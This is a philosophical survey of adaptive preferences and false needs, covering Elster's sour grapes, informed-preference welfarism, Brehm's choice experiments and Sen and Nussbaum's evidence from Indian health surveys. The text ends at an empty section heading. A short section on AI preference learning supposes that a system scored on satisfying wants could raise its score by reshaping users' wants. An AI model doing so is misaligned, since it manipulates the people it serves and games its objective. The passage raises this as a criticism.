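# Adaptive preferences and false needs: rival accounts of wants shaped by constraint

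## Why it matters where a want came from

People's wants depend in part on what their lives have offered them. A woman who grew up where girls leave school at twelve may not want more schooling, and a man who sees the same advertisement every day may come to want what it sells. Philosophers and social theorists have studied such wants under several names, the best known being *adaptive preferences* and *false needs*. *Constraint-shaped wants* is a neutral name for all wants that people have because of limits, pressure or influence in their circumstances, whether or not the wants are faulty. Many are harmless. For example, someone of average height who gives up on playing professional basketball probably has no grievance. Theorists disagree about which of these wants are faulty and what makes them so.

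The dispute matters because much of economics and a good part of moral philosophy measure how well a life is going by whether the person gets what they want. On that measure, one can improve a life by changing the world to fit the person's preferences or by changing the preferences to fit the world. Zinke describes both options in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* for preference utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that satisfies preferences most overall. If Ann would rather have an apple than the banana in her hand, a friend can fetch her an apple or persuade her to prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, one can feed him or persuade him that he would like to die. A theory that counts only satisfied preferences provides no reason of its own to feed him instead of persuading him.

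Zinke's extreme case is a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes every unsatisfied preference and installs an intense preference for whatever happens to be the case. If everybody were plugged in, satisfaction would reach its maximum although nothing outside their heads had improved. People also have preferences about their preferences and would object to the tampering, but the machine can change those preferences first. Yet a ban on changing people's wants also looks wrong. Parents whose daughter longs to be a pop star but sings terribly may do her a kindness by interesting her in painting. One compromise is to satisfy people's existing preferences wherever possible and change them only where it is not. Zinke finds this rule attractive but doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it, because the reasons that come to mind, such as respect for a person's autonomy, do not concern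 the quantity of satisfaction.

Nobody has built the machine, but ordinary hardship can have some of the same effects. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016) is named after the fable of the fox who calls the grapes he cannot reach sour. In it, he asks why want satisfaction should be the criterion of justice when a process that "preempts the choice" may already have shaped the wants. If unmet wants were the only measure, a government that withheld clean water until people stopped wanting it would count as having solved the problem.

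### What a preference is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. Wanting something need not involve a comparison, but most writers on the subject use "want" and "preference" interchangeably. A preference counts as satisfied when the preferred thing comes about, even if the person doesn't feel satisfied or know that it has happened.

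Economists and philosophers disagree about what sort of thing a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices and to leave mental states out of economics. In the simplest version, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if there is some menu of options that includes Y and from which they choose X. In symbols, with C(B) for what the person chooses from menu B:

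X ≽ Y if and only if, for some B, X ∈ C(B) and Y ∈ B.

Preferences inferred from behaviour in this way are called *revealed preferences*. The rival view treats a preference as a state of mind that, together with beliefs, explains the choice. Those who hold this view can also ask people what they prefer, and the answers are called *stated preferences*.

The menu B in the formula is the person's *feasible set*, meaning the options they can choose or believe they can choose. The formula compares only options that appear on a menu together, so revealed preferences can't rank an option that is never on the person's menu. If a village has no clinic, the villagers' behaviour doesn't show how they would rank a clinic visit against a day's work, and an observer could easily mistake this lack of evidence for indifference.

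Even where evidence of people's choices exists, it needs interpreting. Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, objects to Samuelson's approach because an action alone does not show what the person was trying to do, and an observer must know this to tell whether two choices are consistent. The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of Erna, a polite dinner guest who takes nothing when a single apple is left in the bowl, but takes the apple when there is an orange beside it. Her choices break a standard condition of consistency, although her taste for apples has not changed.

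Asking Erna would clear the matter up, but asking reveals less when a person's wants have themselves shrunk. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, observe that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may never have had the experience that would prompt the desire. Such a person could sincerely answer no to a survey asking whether they want freedom.

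### Welfarism and informed preferences

*Welfarism* is the view that we should judge policy only by how far it satisfies people's preferences or makes them happy. The economist Sen and the philosopher Williams treat it as one component of utilitarianism. The others are that actions are right or wrong because of their consequences, and that we assess consequences by adding up everyone's welfare. A welfarist who rejects the adding up, and cares most about the worst-off person, say, still faces the puzzle, because it comes from using people's wants to measure their welfare.

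Nussbaum traces welfarism to a decent motive, respect for persons and a reluctance to impose alien values on them. Its purest form, which she calls subjective welfarism, counts all existing preferences equally. Platonism, her name for the opposite extreme, holds that the fact that people want something has no bearing on whether it is good. She finds hardly any pure examples of either view, though she counts the economist Milton Friedman as a real subjective welfarist. Most welfarists correct people's preferences before counting them.

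The usual way to do so is to replace actual preferences with *informed preferences*, those a person would form with accurate information and some careful thought. The economist John Harsanyi set a stricter standard, distinguishing a person's manifest preferences from the "true" ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Elster, in his chapter of Sen and Williams's volume, describes a version based on experience, in which the preference of a farm labourer who has lived in both the country and the city deserves more weight than that of one who has lived only in the country.

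These corrections work well against plain ignorance. People in a poor country may not realise how unhealthy they are, and it is no insult to tell them. Harsanyi's third condition is harder to apply, because somebody has to decide which states of mind help people choose rationally. Nussbaum argues that if the list includes freedom from fear and a sense of one's own worth, the theory has moved far from welfarism, since it now depends on a view about how people ought to live. Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which better information does not always cure. Sen and Williams add that "true" preferences need not be anybody's actual preferences, so a government could satisfy all of them and leave the whole population discontented.

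Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that welfarists do not need an ideal reasoner with perfect knowledge. They can use the preferences that people are able to form with accurate information and considered judgement, which tend to serve people's own goals better than ill-informed ones do. This is a reasonable answer to the objection that an ideal reasoner is unrealistic, but a weaker answer to the problem of wants shaped by constraint, because a person can know every relevant fact, including that nothing better is available, and want very little as a result.

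Much also depends on whether preferences are evidence of welfare or welfare consists in satisfying them, a distinction Fumagalli draws. If preferences are only evidence, a want that has shrunk to fit bad circumstances is poor evidence, and one can correct for that. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, the want can't be inaccurate in this way, because there is no separate fact about welfare for it to misrepresent.

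### Machines that learn from preferences

AI engineers have adopted a version of the same idea. *Preference learning* means fitting a model of what people value to their choices, ratings or comparisons, and then optimising for that model. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of chatbot answers. Developers train a second model to predict which answer people will favour, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists the approach's assumptions, beginning with the claim that preferences represent human values adequately, and notes that current methods treat preferences as static.

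Both halves of the puzzle arise with this method. The data record choices that people made from the options they had, so a model fitted to them can mistake resignation for taste. And a system scored on how well the world matches people's wants can raise its score by changing either the world or the wants, as Ann's friend could. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying expressed preferences, the definition doesn't distinguish a system that respects people from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. Sen and Williams had made a similar complaint about utilitarian government, writing that any institution that tries to discover people's true preferences will itself form and alter preferences. The same is largely true of a chatbot that its users consult every day.

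### Rationality, ownership and benefit

People can call a want faulty for different reasons. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) finds no consensus among philosophers about what is wrong with adaptive preferences. Some see a failure of autonomy and others a mismatch with what is objectively valuable, while the article itself argues for a failure of rationality. So one can ask of any want whether it is rational, whether it is the person's own, and whether satisfying it would be good for them.

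On a narrow view of rationality, where a want came from hardly matters. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, describes Elster's contrast between a thin theory of rationality, which takes preferences and a feasible set as given, and a broad theory, which also covers whether the preferences and beliefs are themselves rational. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* gives an example of a preference change that only a broad theory can count as irrational. A driver with a long commute cares more about fuel efficiency than about an elegant interior. When the efficient car turns out to be unavailable, the driver decides that efficiency matters less. The new ranking may be consistent, but the commute is just as long, and the car's being unavailable is no reason to care less about fuel.

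Whether a want is the person's own is a question about autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes being autonomous as acting on considerations and desires that are "not simply imposed externally" but belong to one's authentic self. A person can be rational without being autonomous in this sense. A recruit to a sect, for example, may reason faultlessly from aims that the sect drilled into him.

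Satisfying an informed want can also leave a person content but no better off, at least on some theories of welfare. Zinke describes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which someone is injected with an addictive drug and then given as much of it as they want. The person wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection and gets it. Anyone who denies that this improves the person's life needs a standard of benefit other than the number and strength of satisfied desires. Objective-list theories offer one, holding that goods such as health, education and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them.

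Philosophers use two broad kinds of test for wants. *Procedural tests* concern how a want formed, or whether its owner has reflected on it and stands by it, and they set no limit on what is wanted. *Substantive tests* concern what is wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* illustrates the difference with Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who willingly buys the clothes her husband likes, moves city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his. On Harry Frankfurt's influential procedural account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, and hers seems to pass. On a strong substantive account, a preference for subservience is not autonomous, however she arrived at it. Some writers take a middle course, requiring only that a person have self-respect and ruling out no particular want.

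Procedural tests risk approving whatever wants people have learned to embrace under oppression. Substantive tests need someone to say what is worth wanting, and that person may be wrong or may simply come from another culture. Nussbaum doubts that the two kinds of test stay separate for long. She describes poor women in India who watched videos of women like themselves employed as health workers and began to think they could do that work too. If the videos had taught them to stay indoors, nobody would call the result a correction of their preferences, even though the process would have had much the same form. A defender of procedural tests could answer that the real videos widened the range of lives the women considered, while the imagined ones would have narrowed it. That is a difference in process, but it disqualifies a want only if a wider range is worth having, which is a value judgement.

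The Marxist idea of *false consciousness* is an older source of suspicion about contented people's wants. On this view, subordinated people can come to believe things about society and their own interests that hide their subordination and help preserve it. Herbert Marcuse's account of false needs descends from this idea. Nussbaum finds related worries about deformed preferences in liberal writers such as John Stuart Mill.

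Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, objects to a preference that has changed, without the person's awareness or control, because an option was out of reach. Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are concerned that people come to accept, often for life, going without some basic good. They would judge policy by *capabilities*, the real opportunities people have to do or be something valuable. Herbert Marcuse, a German-American philosopher, objects to needs that powerful social interests impose on people and that keep toil and injustice going.

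## Elster: preferences that change because an option is out of reach

Elster first set out his argument in a 1982 chapter, "Sour Grapes: Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants". He opens by asking what a utilitarian would say about the fox in the fable. Keeping the grapes from the fox causes no loss of satisfaction, since he doesn't want them. But the reason he doesn't want them is that he is convinced he can't have them, and so, as *Sour grapes* argues, his preferences can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster included a slightly different version of the chapter in his 1983 book. He called wants like the fox's *adaptive preferences*, a term that other writers have since used more broadly.

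### How a preference adapts

The process begins with an ordinary desire that the person cannot satisfy. Elster writes that it is very hard to live with wanting a great many things one can't possibly achieve. The person relieves this tension by coming to think less of whatever is out of reach. Elster models this on the reduction of *cognitive dissonance*, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for the discomfort people feel when their thoughts or actions clash. He attributes the change in preference to a drive rather than a desire, because the person never sets out to bring it about.

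One can write the result as a change in a ranking. Let x be eating the grapes and y going without them:

- while x and y are both feasible, the fox prefers x to y;
- once only y is feasible, he prefers y to x.

This is sour grapes in Elster's sense only if the loss of x is the whole cause of the change. A fox who had tasted the grapes, or become allergic to them, would have another reason to rank them lower.

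The fable fits this definition imperfectly. In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton notes that the fox is mistaken, because the grapes are not sour. The fox could have stopped wanting them without believing anything false about them. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) makes the same distinction more sharply, separating the fox's conclusion that he would be better off not wanting those grapes from the conclusion that they would not be worth wanting for anyone. Elster is mainly interested in changes of taste, though he admits that these can be hard to tell from changes of belief.

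Elster also observes that adaptation tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting less than they could get. It works more often by running down the unavailable option than by raising the person's opinion of the available one. Breakey suggests an explanation for both tendencies. A rejected lover works up scorn for the person who turned him down and dwells on her faults whenever she comes to mind, while his original desire survives. This would also explain why the scorn can vanish the moment she changes her mind. If Breakey is right, the underlying preference in some of Elster's cases hasn't changed.

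### Other ways in which wants and options come to match

People whose wants fit their options have not necessarily adapted. Elster distinguishes sour grapes from several processes with similar causes or results, and he illustrates the difference from two of them with someone who fails to get a promotion they coveted. They may decide that their superiors are afraid of their ability. This is wishful thinking, a comforting error about the facts that leaves their desire for the job unchanged. They may come to feel that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes. Or they may recognise their frustration and set about enjoying the free time that a humbler job allows. Elster calls this *character planning*, which means deliberately changing one's desires to fit what is possible. The Stoics and Buddhists recommended it, and Elster thinks it can make people happier without making them less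 autonomous.

Sour grapes and character planning can also have different results. A man in an imperfect marriage may dwell on the defects of the women who rejected him, or he may cultivate his wife's good points. Both make him less frustrated, but the second also gives him more to enjoy. Still, Elster concedes that in general one can distinguish the two only by looking at how the want formed, and outsiders seldom have evidence about that.

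With *precommitment*, the want comes first and the person narrows their options to suit it. Some couples marry partly so that neither can leave on a whim, while others refuse to marry so they can be sure they are staying together out of love and have not merely adapted to having no way out. A couple cannot have both assurances. Elster also points out that when people restrict their options because of a preference, the restriction may end up sustaining a preference they would have lost had they left themselves free.

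Manipulation requires someone else to change a person's wants on purpose. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, used this possibility to argue against the view that freedom is the ability to do what one wants. On that view, a ruler could free his subjects by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Elster agrees that satisfying manipulated wants does not measure freedom, but he treats sour grapes as a separate case because it needs no manipulator. Rulers may benefit when people are content with little, but on his account people adapt because they would find frustration intolerable.

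Elster calls the opposite of sour grapes *counteradaptive* preference. Someone who prefers London while living in Paris, and Paris while living in London, has wants that depend on what is feasible just as much as the fox's do. Elster finds this less morally troubling. Getting over it makes a person both more autonomous and more satisfied, whereas getting over sour grapes may make a person more autonomous but less happy.

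### Two signs that a preference has adapted

Direct evidence of how a want formed is rare, so Elster looks for indirect signs of adaptation. One sign is that the preference reverses when the person's earlier options return. In his example, a farm labourer who is reluctant to leave the countryside moves to the city and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, or he may only have got used to it. If he moves back to the farm, he should soon prefer it again if he had only adapted, but go on preferring the city if he had learned something. Elster doesn't claim the sign is infallible, since addictions can be irreversible too and people who have learned one thing may later learn another.

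The difference matters to a utilitarian, who can allow for learning by counting informed preferences. (Elster adds the reservation that people brought up in the country every second year would choose with more information but have less character.) But if the labourer simply comes to prefer wherever he is, his preferences don't help planners decide where he should live. On that assumption, Elster writes, "we do not have to bother with preferences at all".

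He also proposes, tentatively, an exact condition that autonomous preferences should meet. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, and let P₁ and P₂ stand for "is strictly preferred to" as the person ranks things under each. Then for no options x and y should it be true that

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

For Elster, a change in what is available may turn a preference into indifference, or indifference into a preference, but it should not reverse a preference. A fox who gives up on grapes has no reason to start preferring strawberries to raspberries if he previously preferred raspberries. Elster also imagines a free man who would rather be free than be a prisoner in a concentration camp, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Once inside the camp, the man comes to rank being a guard first, being free second and being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment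 but still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have seen "a truly Stoic mastery of self".

The condition detects only outright reversals of preference. A fox who gradually becomes indifferent to grapes satisfies it, even if the change happened entirely without his awareness. Meeting the condition is therefore only weak evidence that a want is autonomous, though violating it is fairly strong evidence that something has gone wrong.

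Elster's other sign is a lack of freedom to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay in her village, is free to stay and knows that she is free to leave, then necessity can't have produced the want. He therefore defines how free a person is by the number and importance of the things they want to do, are free to do and are free *not* to do. A villager who can't leave may still have an autonomous wish to stay, so the lack of an alternative only justifies suspecting that necessity produced the wish. That suspicion weakens if she also wants many things she can't have, because this suggests that her wants don't generally adjust to what is available.

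Elster claims only that the test rules out adaptation to necessity, and he says he has no general criterion for autonomous wants. Another difficulty is that the test concerns present options. A woman who grew up when no employer would hire women might still not want a job years after employers began to hire them. Her refusal passes the test because she is now free to take a job, even though the earlier lack of jobs may explain why she doesn't want one. This result is hard to reconcile with Elster's own conclusion that "ethics needs history", by which he means that one can't always tell from people's present preferences how much those preferences should count.

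### The Industrial Revolution

In his main argument against utilitarianism, Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing. Historians have used wages, mortality, illness and employment to debate whether living standards rose between 1750 and 1850. Elster asks what would follow if people's wants rose faster than their ability to satisfy them.

Elster compares life before industrialisation (x), life after it (y) and a more advanced industrial society that spreads the benefits further (z). As an illustration of his assumptions, the population's total satisfaction in x might be 100, given the wants people have there, and by those wants both y and z would score lower. After industrialisation people want more. Judged by their new wants, x would yield only 40, while y yields 80 and z would yield 95. People are less satisfied than they were before industrialisation, but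 they would hate to go back to x, and they can see that z would be better.

A utilitarian who uses only the order in which people rank outcomes cannot recommend either x or y, because the old preferences favour x, the new ones favour y, and the theory gives no reason to side with either. A utilitarian who adds up quantities of satisfaction concludes that x was better, because 100 is more than 80. Elster finds this conclusion unacceptable because it would let the slightest loss of welfare outweigh even a large gain in autonomy, and he thinks there must be cases where autonomy matters more. By the same reasoning, society could solve its problems by handing out tranquillisers. He sides with Friedrich Engels, who thought that the old rural existence, however cosy, was "not worthy of human beings".

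Elster acknowledges that the argument depends on an ethical intuition. A utilitarian who doesn't share it can accept the verdict for x. The argument also depends on why people in y are dissatisfied. If they had only formed unrealistic hopes, a utilitarian could dismiss their frustration as the product of irrational beliefs. Elster thinks nobody can dismiss frustrated ambition that way without first judging which wants are good. But hopes and ambitions feed each other, so historians would struggle to separate them. He admits that this leaves "a gap in my argument". He also limits his conclusion to early industrialisation, because he thinks the pursuit of ever more goods eventually stops being a liberation and becomes an addiction.

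Elster finds the same ambiguity in *The American Soldier* (1949), a large study of the US armed forces. Men were more frustrated about promotion in the services where their chances of it were good. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that frequent promotions had raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests that the men had adapted to doing without promotion where it was rare, and allowed themselves to want it where it became common and was given according to general rules. Either explanation would account for the correlation.

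### Is adaptation a fault at all?

Martha Nussbaum objects that much adaptation is healthy. Children who want to fly like birds stop wanting to, and are better off for it. Someone who dreamed as a child of becoming a great opera singer usually gives up the idea too. Few people deliberately set out to change their desires in this way, so on Elster's account these changes look like failures of autonomy. Nussbaum thinks this is wrong, and that one can't tell whether an adaptation is bad without asking what the person has given up.

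The philosopher David Enoch, who himself looks for the fault in unjust circumstances, makes a point that rules out some of these examples. Someone who takes the second-best option because the best is unavailable has adapted only if they would now refuse the best if offered it. Most adults never think about flying, but many would presumably be delighted to have wings. They have lost hope, and perhaps interest, but their ranking hasn't changed. The opera singer is a better example for Nussbaum. A contented nurse who once dreamed of the stage might sincerely turn down a great voice and the career that came with it. Her ranking has reversed, perhaps without her deciding that it should, and it's hard to see what is wrong with that.

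Breakey thinks Elster draws too sharp a line between conscious planning and blind adaptation. Breakey describes a middle case, *Hellenistic adaptation*, named after the Stoics and Epicureans, in which a person stops wanting something because wanting it was making them unhappy. People who burn old photographs after a break-up, or tell themselves to grow up, are trying to change their desires without anything like a Stoic's training. Breakey argues that this much awareness may be enough for autonomy. That seems right for people who burn photographs, but the category also includes largely unconscious changes. Such a change may do the person good, though it is much less obvious that they chose it.

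Elster's distinction also has a weakness in how it treats deliberate character planning. A servant who realises that her employer will never let her leave might train herself to want nothing beyond the house. She has planned her character as deliberately as any Stoic, so her preference need not count as adaptive in Elster's sense. Anyone troubled by her case must therefore object to something other than a blind psychological process.

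The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues in his 2009 article "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences", which Breakey quotes, that an adaptive preference is rational as long as the person would endorse it on reflection, regardless of how it arose. Breakey's example of Amy shows the appeal of this view. Her parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent for tennis and forced her to practise relentlessly. As an adult, free of them, she loves the game and would miss it deeply. Stopping her from playing because of how she came to like it would only harm her again.

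Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, writes that if he were revising his earlier article, he would say explicitly that people must reflect on the process that formed the preference as well as on its content. This makes the test considerably harder to pass. The fox would have to consider whether he likes grapes and also whether he would have liked them if they had hung lower. The test helps less when upbringing has shaped the standards a person uses to reflect. The Deferential Wife of the previous section might learn exactly how she came to put her husband first and conclude that her parents had raised her well.

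In "Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences" (2011), Ben Colburn agrees with Elster that sour grapes undermine autonomy but offers a different explanation. He attributes the problem to *covert influence*, which works only if the person is unaware of it. The fox could hardly go on despising the grapes if he knew he despised them because they were too high. Character planning avoids this objection because the planner is aware of what is shaping the preference.

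Bruckner replies that Colburn has not shown anything to be wrong with preferences that arise covertly. Bruckner discusses someone who learns the real cause of their taste for ice cream and goes on liking it. The cause of a preference is separate from its justification, and what first produced a preference need not be what sustains it. Colburn could repair the account by adding that a covert influence is objectionable only if the person would repudiate the preference on discovering the influence, and Bruckner sees signs that Colburn is sympathetic to this. The two positions would then be similar, since both would depend on what the person would think of the preference after learning its origin.

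Others reject Elster's starting point. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) denies that autonomy basically conflicts with adjusting one's desires to what is possible. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) argues that philosophers have been wrong to treat adaptation as what needs explaining. The cases of the opera singer and Amy suggest that adaptation is not enough to make a want faulty. But adaptation could still be part of what is wrong in other cases, and Elster's argument about the Industrial Revolution needs only some such cases.

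### Do people devalue what they cannot have?

Elster took his mechanism from psychology, so we can ask how good the evidence for it is there. The classic experiment is in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives* (1956), by Festinger's student Jack Brehm. He asked 225 women studying psychology at the University of Minnesota to rate eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on an eight-point scale. As payment, he let most of them choose between two of the products, which he had selected. They then rated all eight again.

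When women chose between two products they had rated similarly, the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected products widened by an average of 0.92 points, after correction for the ordinary drift of repeated ratings. Most of this came from the rejected product, whose rating fell by 0.66. When the initial ratings were further apart, the gap widened by 0.62, which is not significantly different from 0.92. Other women read short reports on the two products before rating them again. Their gap widened by 0.79 when the initial ratings were close and 0.11 when they were further apart, a significant difference. Each of these averages comes from about 30 women. For half a century, psychologists took results like these as evidence that choosing changes what people want.

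Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), argued that such results could appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Jane and John each rank fifteen items, and both put item A seventh and item B ninth. Offered a choice between the two, Jane takes A and John takes B. Rankings measure preferences imperfectly, and the choices provide more information about them. Jane probably preferred A all along, while John's ranking may have been a mistake. When they rank the items again, we would expect Jane to keep A ahead and John to move B up, even though neither has changed their mind.

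Experimenters often made matters worse by discarding people like John, who on average make up about a quarter of participants. Brehm discarded 48 women who chose the product they had rated lower. He reported that leaving them out could not explain his main results, because their ratings had also shifted, if anything, in favour of what they chose. But Chen and Risen would expect such a shift if the ratings were imperfect. They tested their argument in two experiments by comparing only ratings that people gave before choosing. The gap between the ratings of the items people later chose and those they later rejected still widened, which the choice could not have caused.

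This shows that the traditional design can't establish a change of preference, though one may still occur. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), found that the theorem behind the objection is false in general but holds in a more restricted form. They also point to experiments with *blind* choices, in which people don't know what they are picking, so their choices can't reveal existing preferences. The ratings still moved apart in these experiments. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) revisited the question in light of Chen and Risen's criticism and concluded that choices change preferences as well as revealing them.

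Studies disagree on whether choosing changes preferences. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* (2009) reports an experiment that asked participants to compare the items explicitly and found no evidence of an effect. But PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which 39 undergraduates rated 80 holiday destinations, chose between similar ones, and rated them all again immediately afterwards and three years later. The shifts in preference appeared to last. Choosing probably does change preferences somewhat, but by less than the older experiments suggested.

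Even a secure finding of this kind would support Elster only indirectly, because the fox does not choose to go without grapes. Someone who rejects a toaster may think less of it because they have a decision to justify. Brehm's data allow a rough check of whether being unavailable is enough to make a product less attractive. Besides the two products on offer, each woman had rated six others that she had no chance of taking home. If unavailability were enough, those ratings should have fallen, but they barely changed. The average change was a rise of 0.05 points for products without a report and a fall of 0.07 for products with one. Another 30 women received a product without being offered a choice, and on average they rated it no higher afterwards. But the women had only a single session in which to adapt, and few can have strongly wanted a product such as a desk lamp. Elster's mechanism starts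 from a desire whose frustration is hard to live with, and nothing in the experiment would have caused such frustration.

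## Sen and Nussbaum: acceptance of deprivation

The fox in Elster's account wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but many deprived people have never wanted what they lack. A girl who grows up in a village where no woman can read may never want to read, so she has no frustrated desire to get rid of. Elster suggests looking for a reversal in preferences, but an observer would not find one in her case because she has only ever had one set of options.

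Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are mainly concerned with people who accept going without some basic good because they have got used to its absence or learned that it is not for people like them. In the broad sense that comes from their work, this acceptance is an adaptive preference. Nussbaum points out that Sen's cases include lifelong habituation, which Elster's definition leaves out. But Sen's cases all involve something central to human life, such as food or health, so they do not include a short man who gives up his dream of playing basketball.

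### How acceptance can prolong deprivation

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) gives several reasons why deprived people might accept their situation. They may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, or convinced that the existing order is legitimate. Taking pleasure in small mercies makes sense in these circumstances, and "cutting desires to shape" can save people from serious disappointment. But Sen insists that an underfed and overworked person is deprived, however content she may be.

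He also explains how acceptance can make deprivation worse. Members of a household gain by cooperating, but their interests conflict over who eats what and who does which work. In the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining, the outcome depends partly on how each person would fare if they failed to agree. Sen thinks it also depends on how people see themselves and each other. Other things being equal, a woman who attaches less value to her own well-being will get a worse deal, and so will a woman whose family doesn't think she contributes much. (Families tend to give more credit for earning money than for unpaid work, however many hours the unpaid work takes.) A worse deal may mean less schooling or no job outside the home, which weakens her position in later bargaining and can put her daughters at a disadvantage too. Sen specifies only the direction of these effects.

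Researchers had often observed that rural Indian women asked about their own welfare might find the question unintelligible or answer it for their whole family. Some writers concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply in such societies. Sen replies that illness and undernourishment harm a woman whether or not she thinks about her welfare, and that political activity and paid work can quickly change how women see themselves. He also distinguishes a person's well-being from their *agency*, meaning their pursuit of whatever goals they have. A mother who goes hungry because she gives her children her share of the food may still be achieving what matters most to her.

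For this reason Sen prefers to look at people's capabilities, such as whether they can get enough to eat, avoid preventable illness, read and write, and appear in public without shame. Evidence about these capabilities doesn't depend on whether anyone complains. When Sen was writing, there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America, but only 93 in India. He calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched the African average. These figures show unequal chances of survival, but not whether the women accepted the inequality.

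### The 1944 survey and later tests

Sen's best-known evidence of acceptance comes from a health survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results as *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In "Rights and Capabilities", Sen reports that 48.5% of widowers described themselves as ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. For "indifferent" health alone, the figures were 45.6% and zero. Nussbaum gives 45.6% as the widowers' total for both answers, which seems to be a slip but hardly affects the contrast.

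Widows in India tended to have especially poor access to food and health care, so one would expect them to complain more than widowers. Sen concludes that they had quietly accepted their deprivation, and that this distorts the calculations of utilitarians who rely on people's satisfaction. But his inference depends on the condition of widows in general, and neither he nor Nussbaum compares the survey answers with medical examinations of the same people. The widows may have known they were ill but been reluctant to tell an official. Relatives may also have answered for some of them, a possible source of bias in Indian health surveys (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, *Morbidity in India since 1944*, 2017).

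Nussbaum remarks of the widowers' answers that privileged people get used to being looked after and may feel unusually discontented when their carer is gone. Some of the men may also have been in poor health. A much later study, *Widowhood status, morbidity and mortality in India*, found that widowers fared worse in both illness and mortality, and suggested that they received less care and lived less healthily after their wives died.

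Even if the widows really thought they were well, this would show only that they were mistaken about their health. They might still have wanted to be healthier. The survey is therefore a better objection to measuring welfare by reported satisfaction than to measuring it by informed preferences.

Sen returned to the subject in 2002, comparing Indian states. Kerala had the highest literacy and longevity in the country and by far the highest rate of reported illness, while Bihar, with its poor schools and medical services, had one of the lowest. Disease by disease, people in the United States reported even more illness than people in Kerala. Sen's explanation is that education and medical care help people recognise their illnesses.

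Comparisons of richer and poorer individuals have given mixed results. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Subramanian and others, in which people without formal education were about two and a half times as likely to report having been sick in the previous 15 days as people with more than 12 years of it. Srinivasan and colleagues also found, in data from 2014, that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. An earlier study within Kerala found the reverse, with the highest-spending households 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending. These findings don't show whether poor people under-report illness, because they could be so much sicker than rich people that they report more illness while still overlooking much of it.

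To find out, researchers have to compare people's reports with measurements. In *Cognitive impairment and reporting of hypertension among adults in India* (2025), 29.4% of the poorest fifth had high blood pressure when measured, but only 20.2% reported it. In the richest fifth, 31.4% had it and 34.3% reported it. This looks like the pattern Sen would expect, but high blood pressure often has no symptoms, and the survey analysed in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) asked whether a health professional had ever told people they had it. A low figure may therefore mean that few people had seen a doctor, whatever their attitude to their health. Women's reports were closer to the measurements than men's. Among women, 29.2% had high blood pressure and 28.6% reported it, compared with 31.7% and 23.4% of men. *Inconsistency in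 prevalence of hypertension based on self-reports* likewise found that self-reports understated the condition by 20% among women and 55% among men. So these surveys do not support the idea that Indian women generally under-report ill health more than men do.

Jyani, Prinja and colleagues (2023), in *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?*, tested whether poor people regard ill health as less serious. They asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to choose between living for ten years with particular health problems and living for a shorter time in perfect health. Someone who finds six healthy years just as good as ten years with the problems gives that condition a value of 0.6. The average value was 0.152 in the poorest fifth and 0.161 in the richest, not a significant difference, and men and women gave almost identical values. People with chronic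 illnesses rated the imagined conditions as worse than healthy people did, although one might expect them to have got used to ill health. Jyani and colleagues conclude that Sen's hypothesis does not explain differences in reported illness. But they asked about conditions the interviewer described, and a woman who agrees that severe pain is terrible might still regard her own back pain as a normal part of life.

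Self-reported happiness raises the same difficulty. In villages in Rajasthan, more than half of adults were anaemic and about nine in ten were thin, yet people did not rate their happiness especially low. They may have been resigned to their circumstances or have compared themselves with neighbours who were no better off.

### Seeing a bad situation, and seeing a wrong

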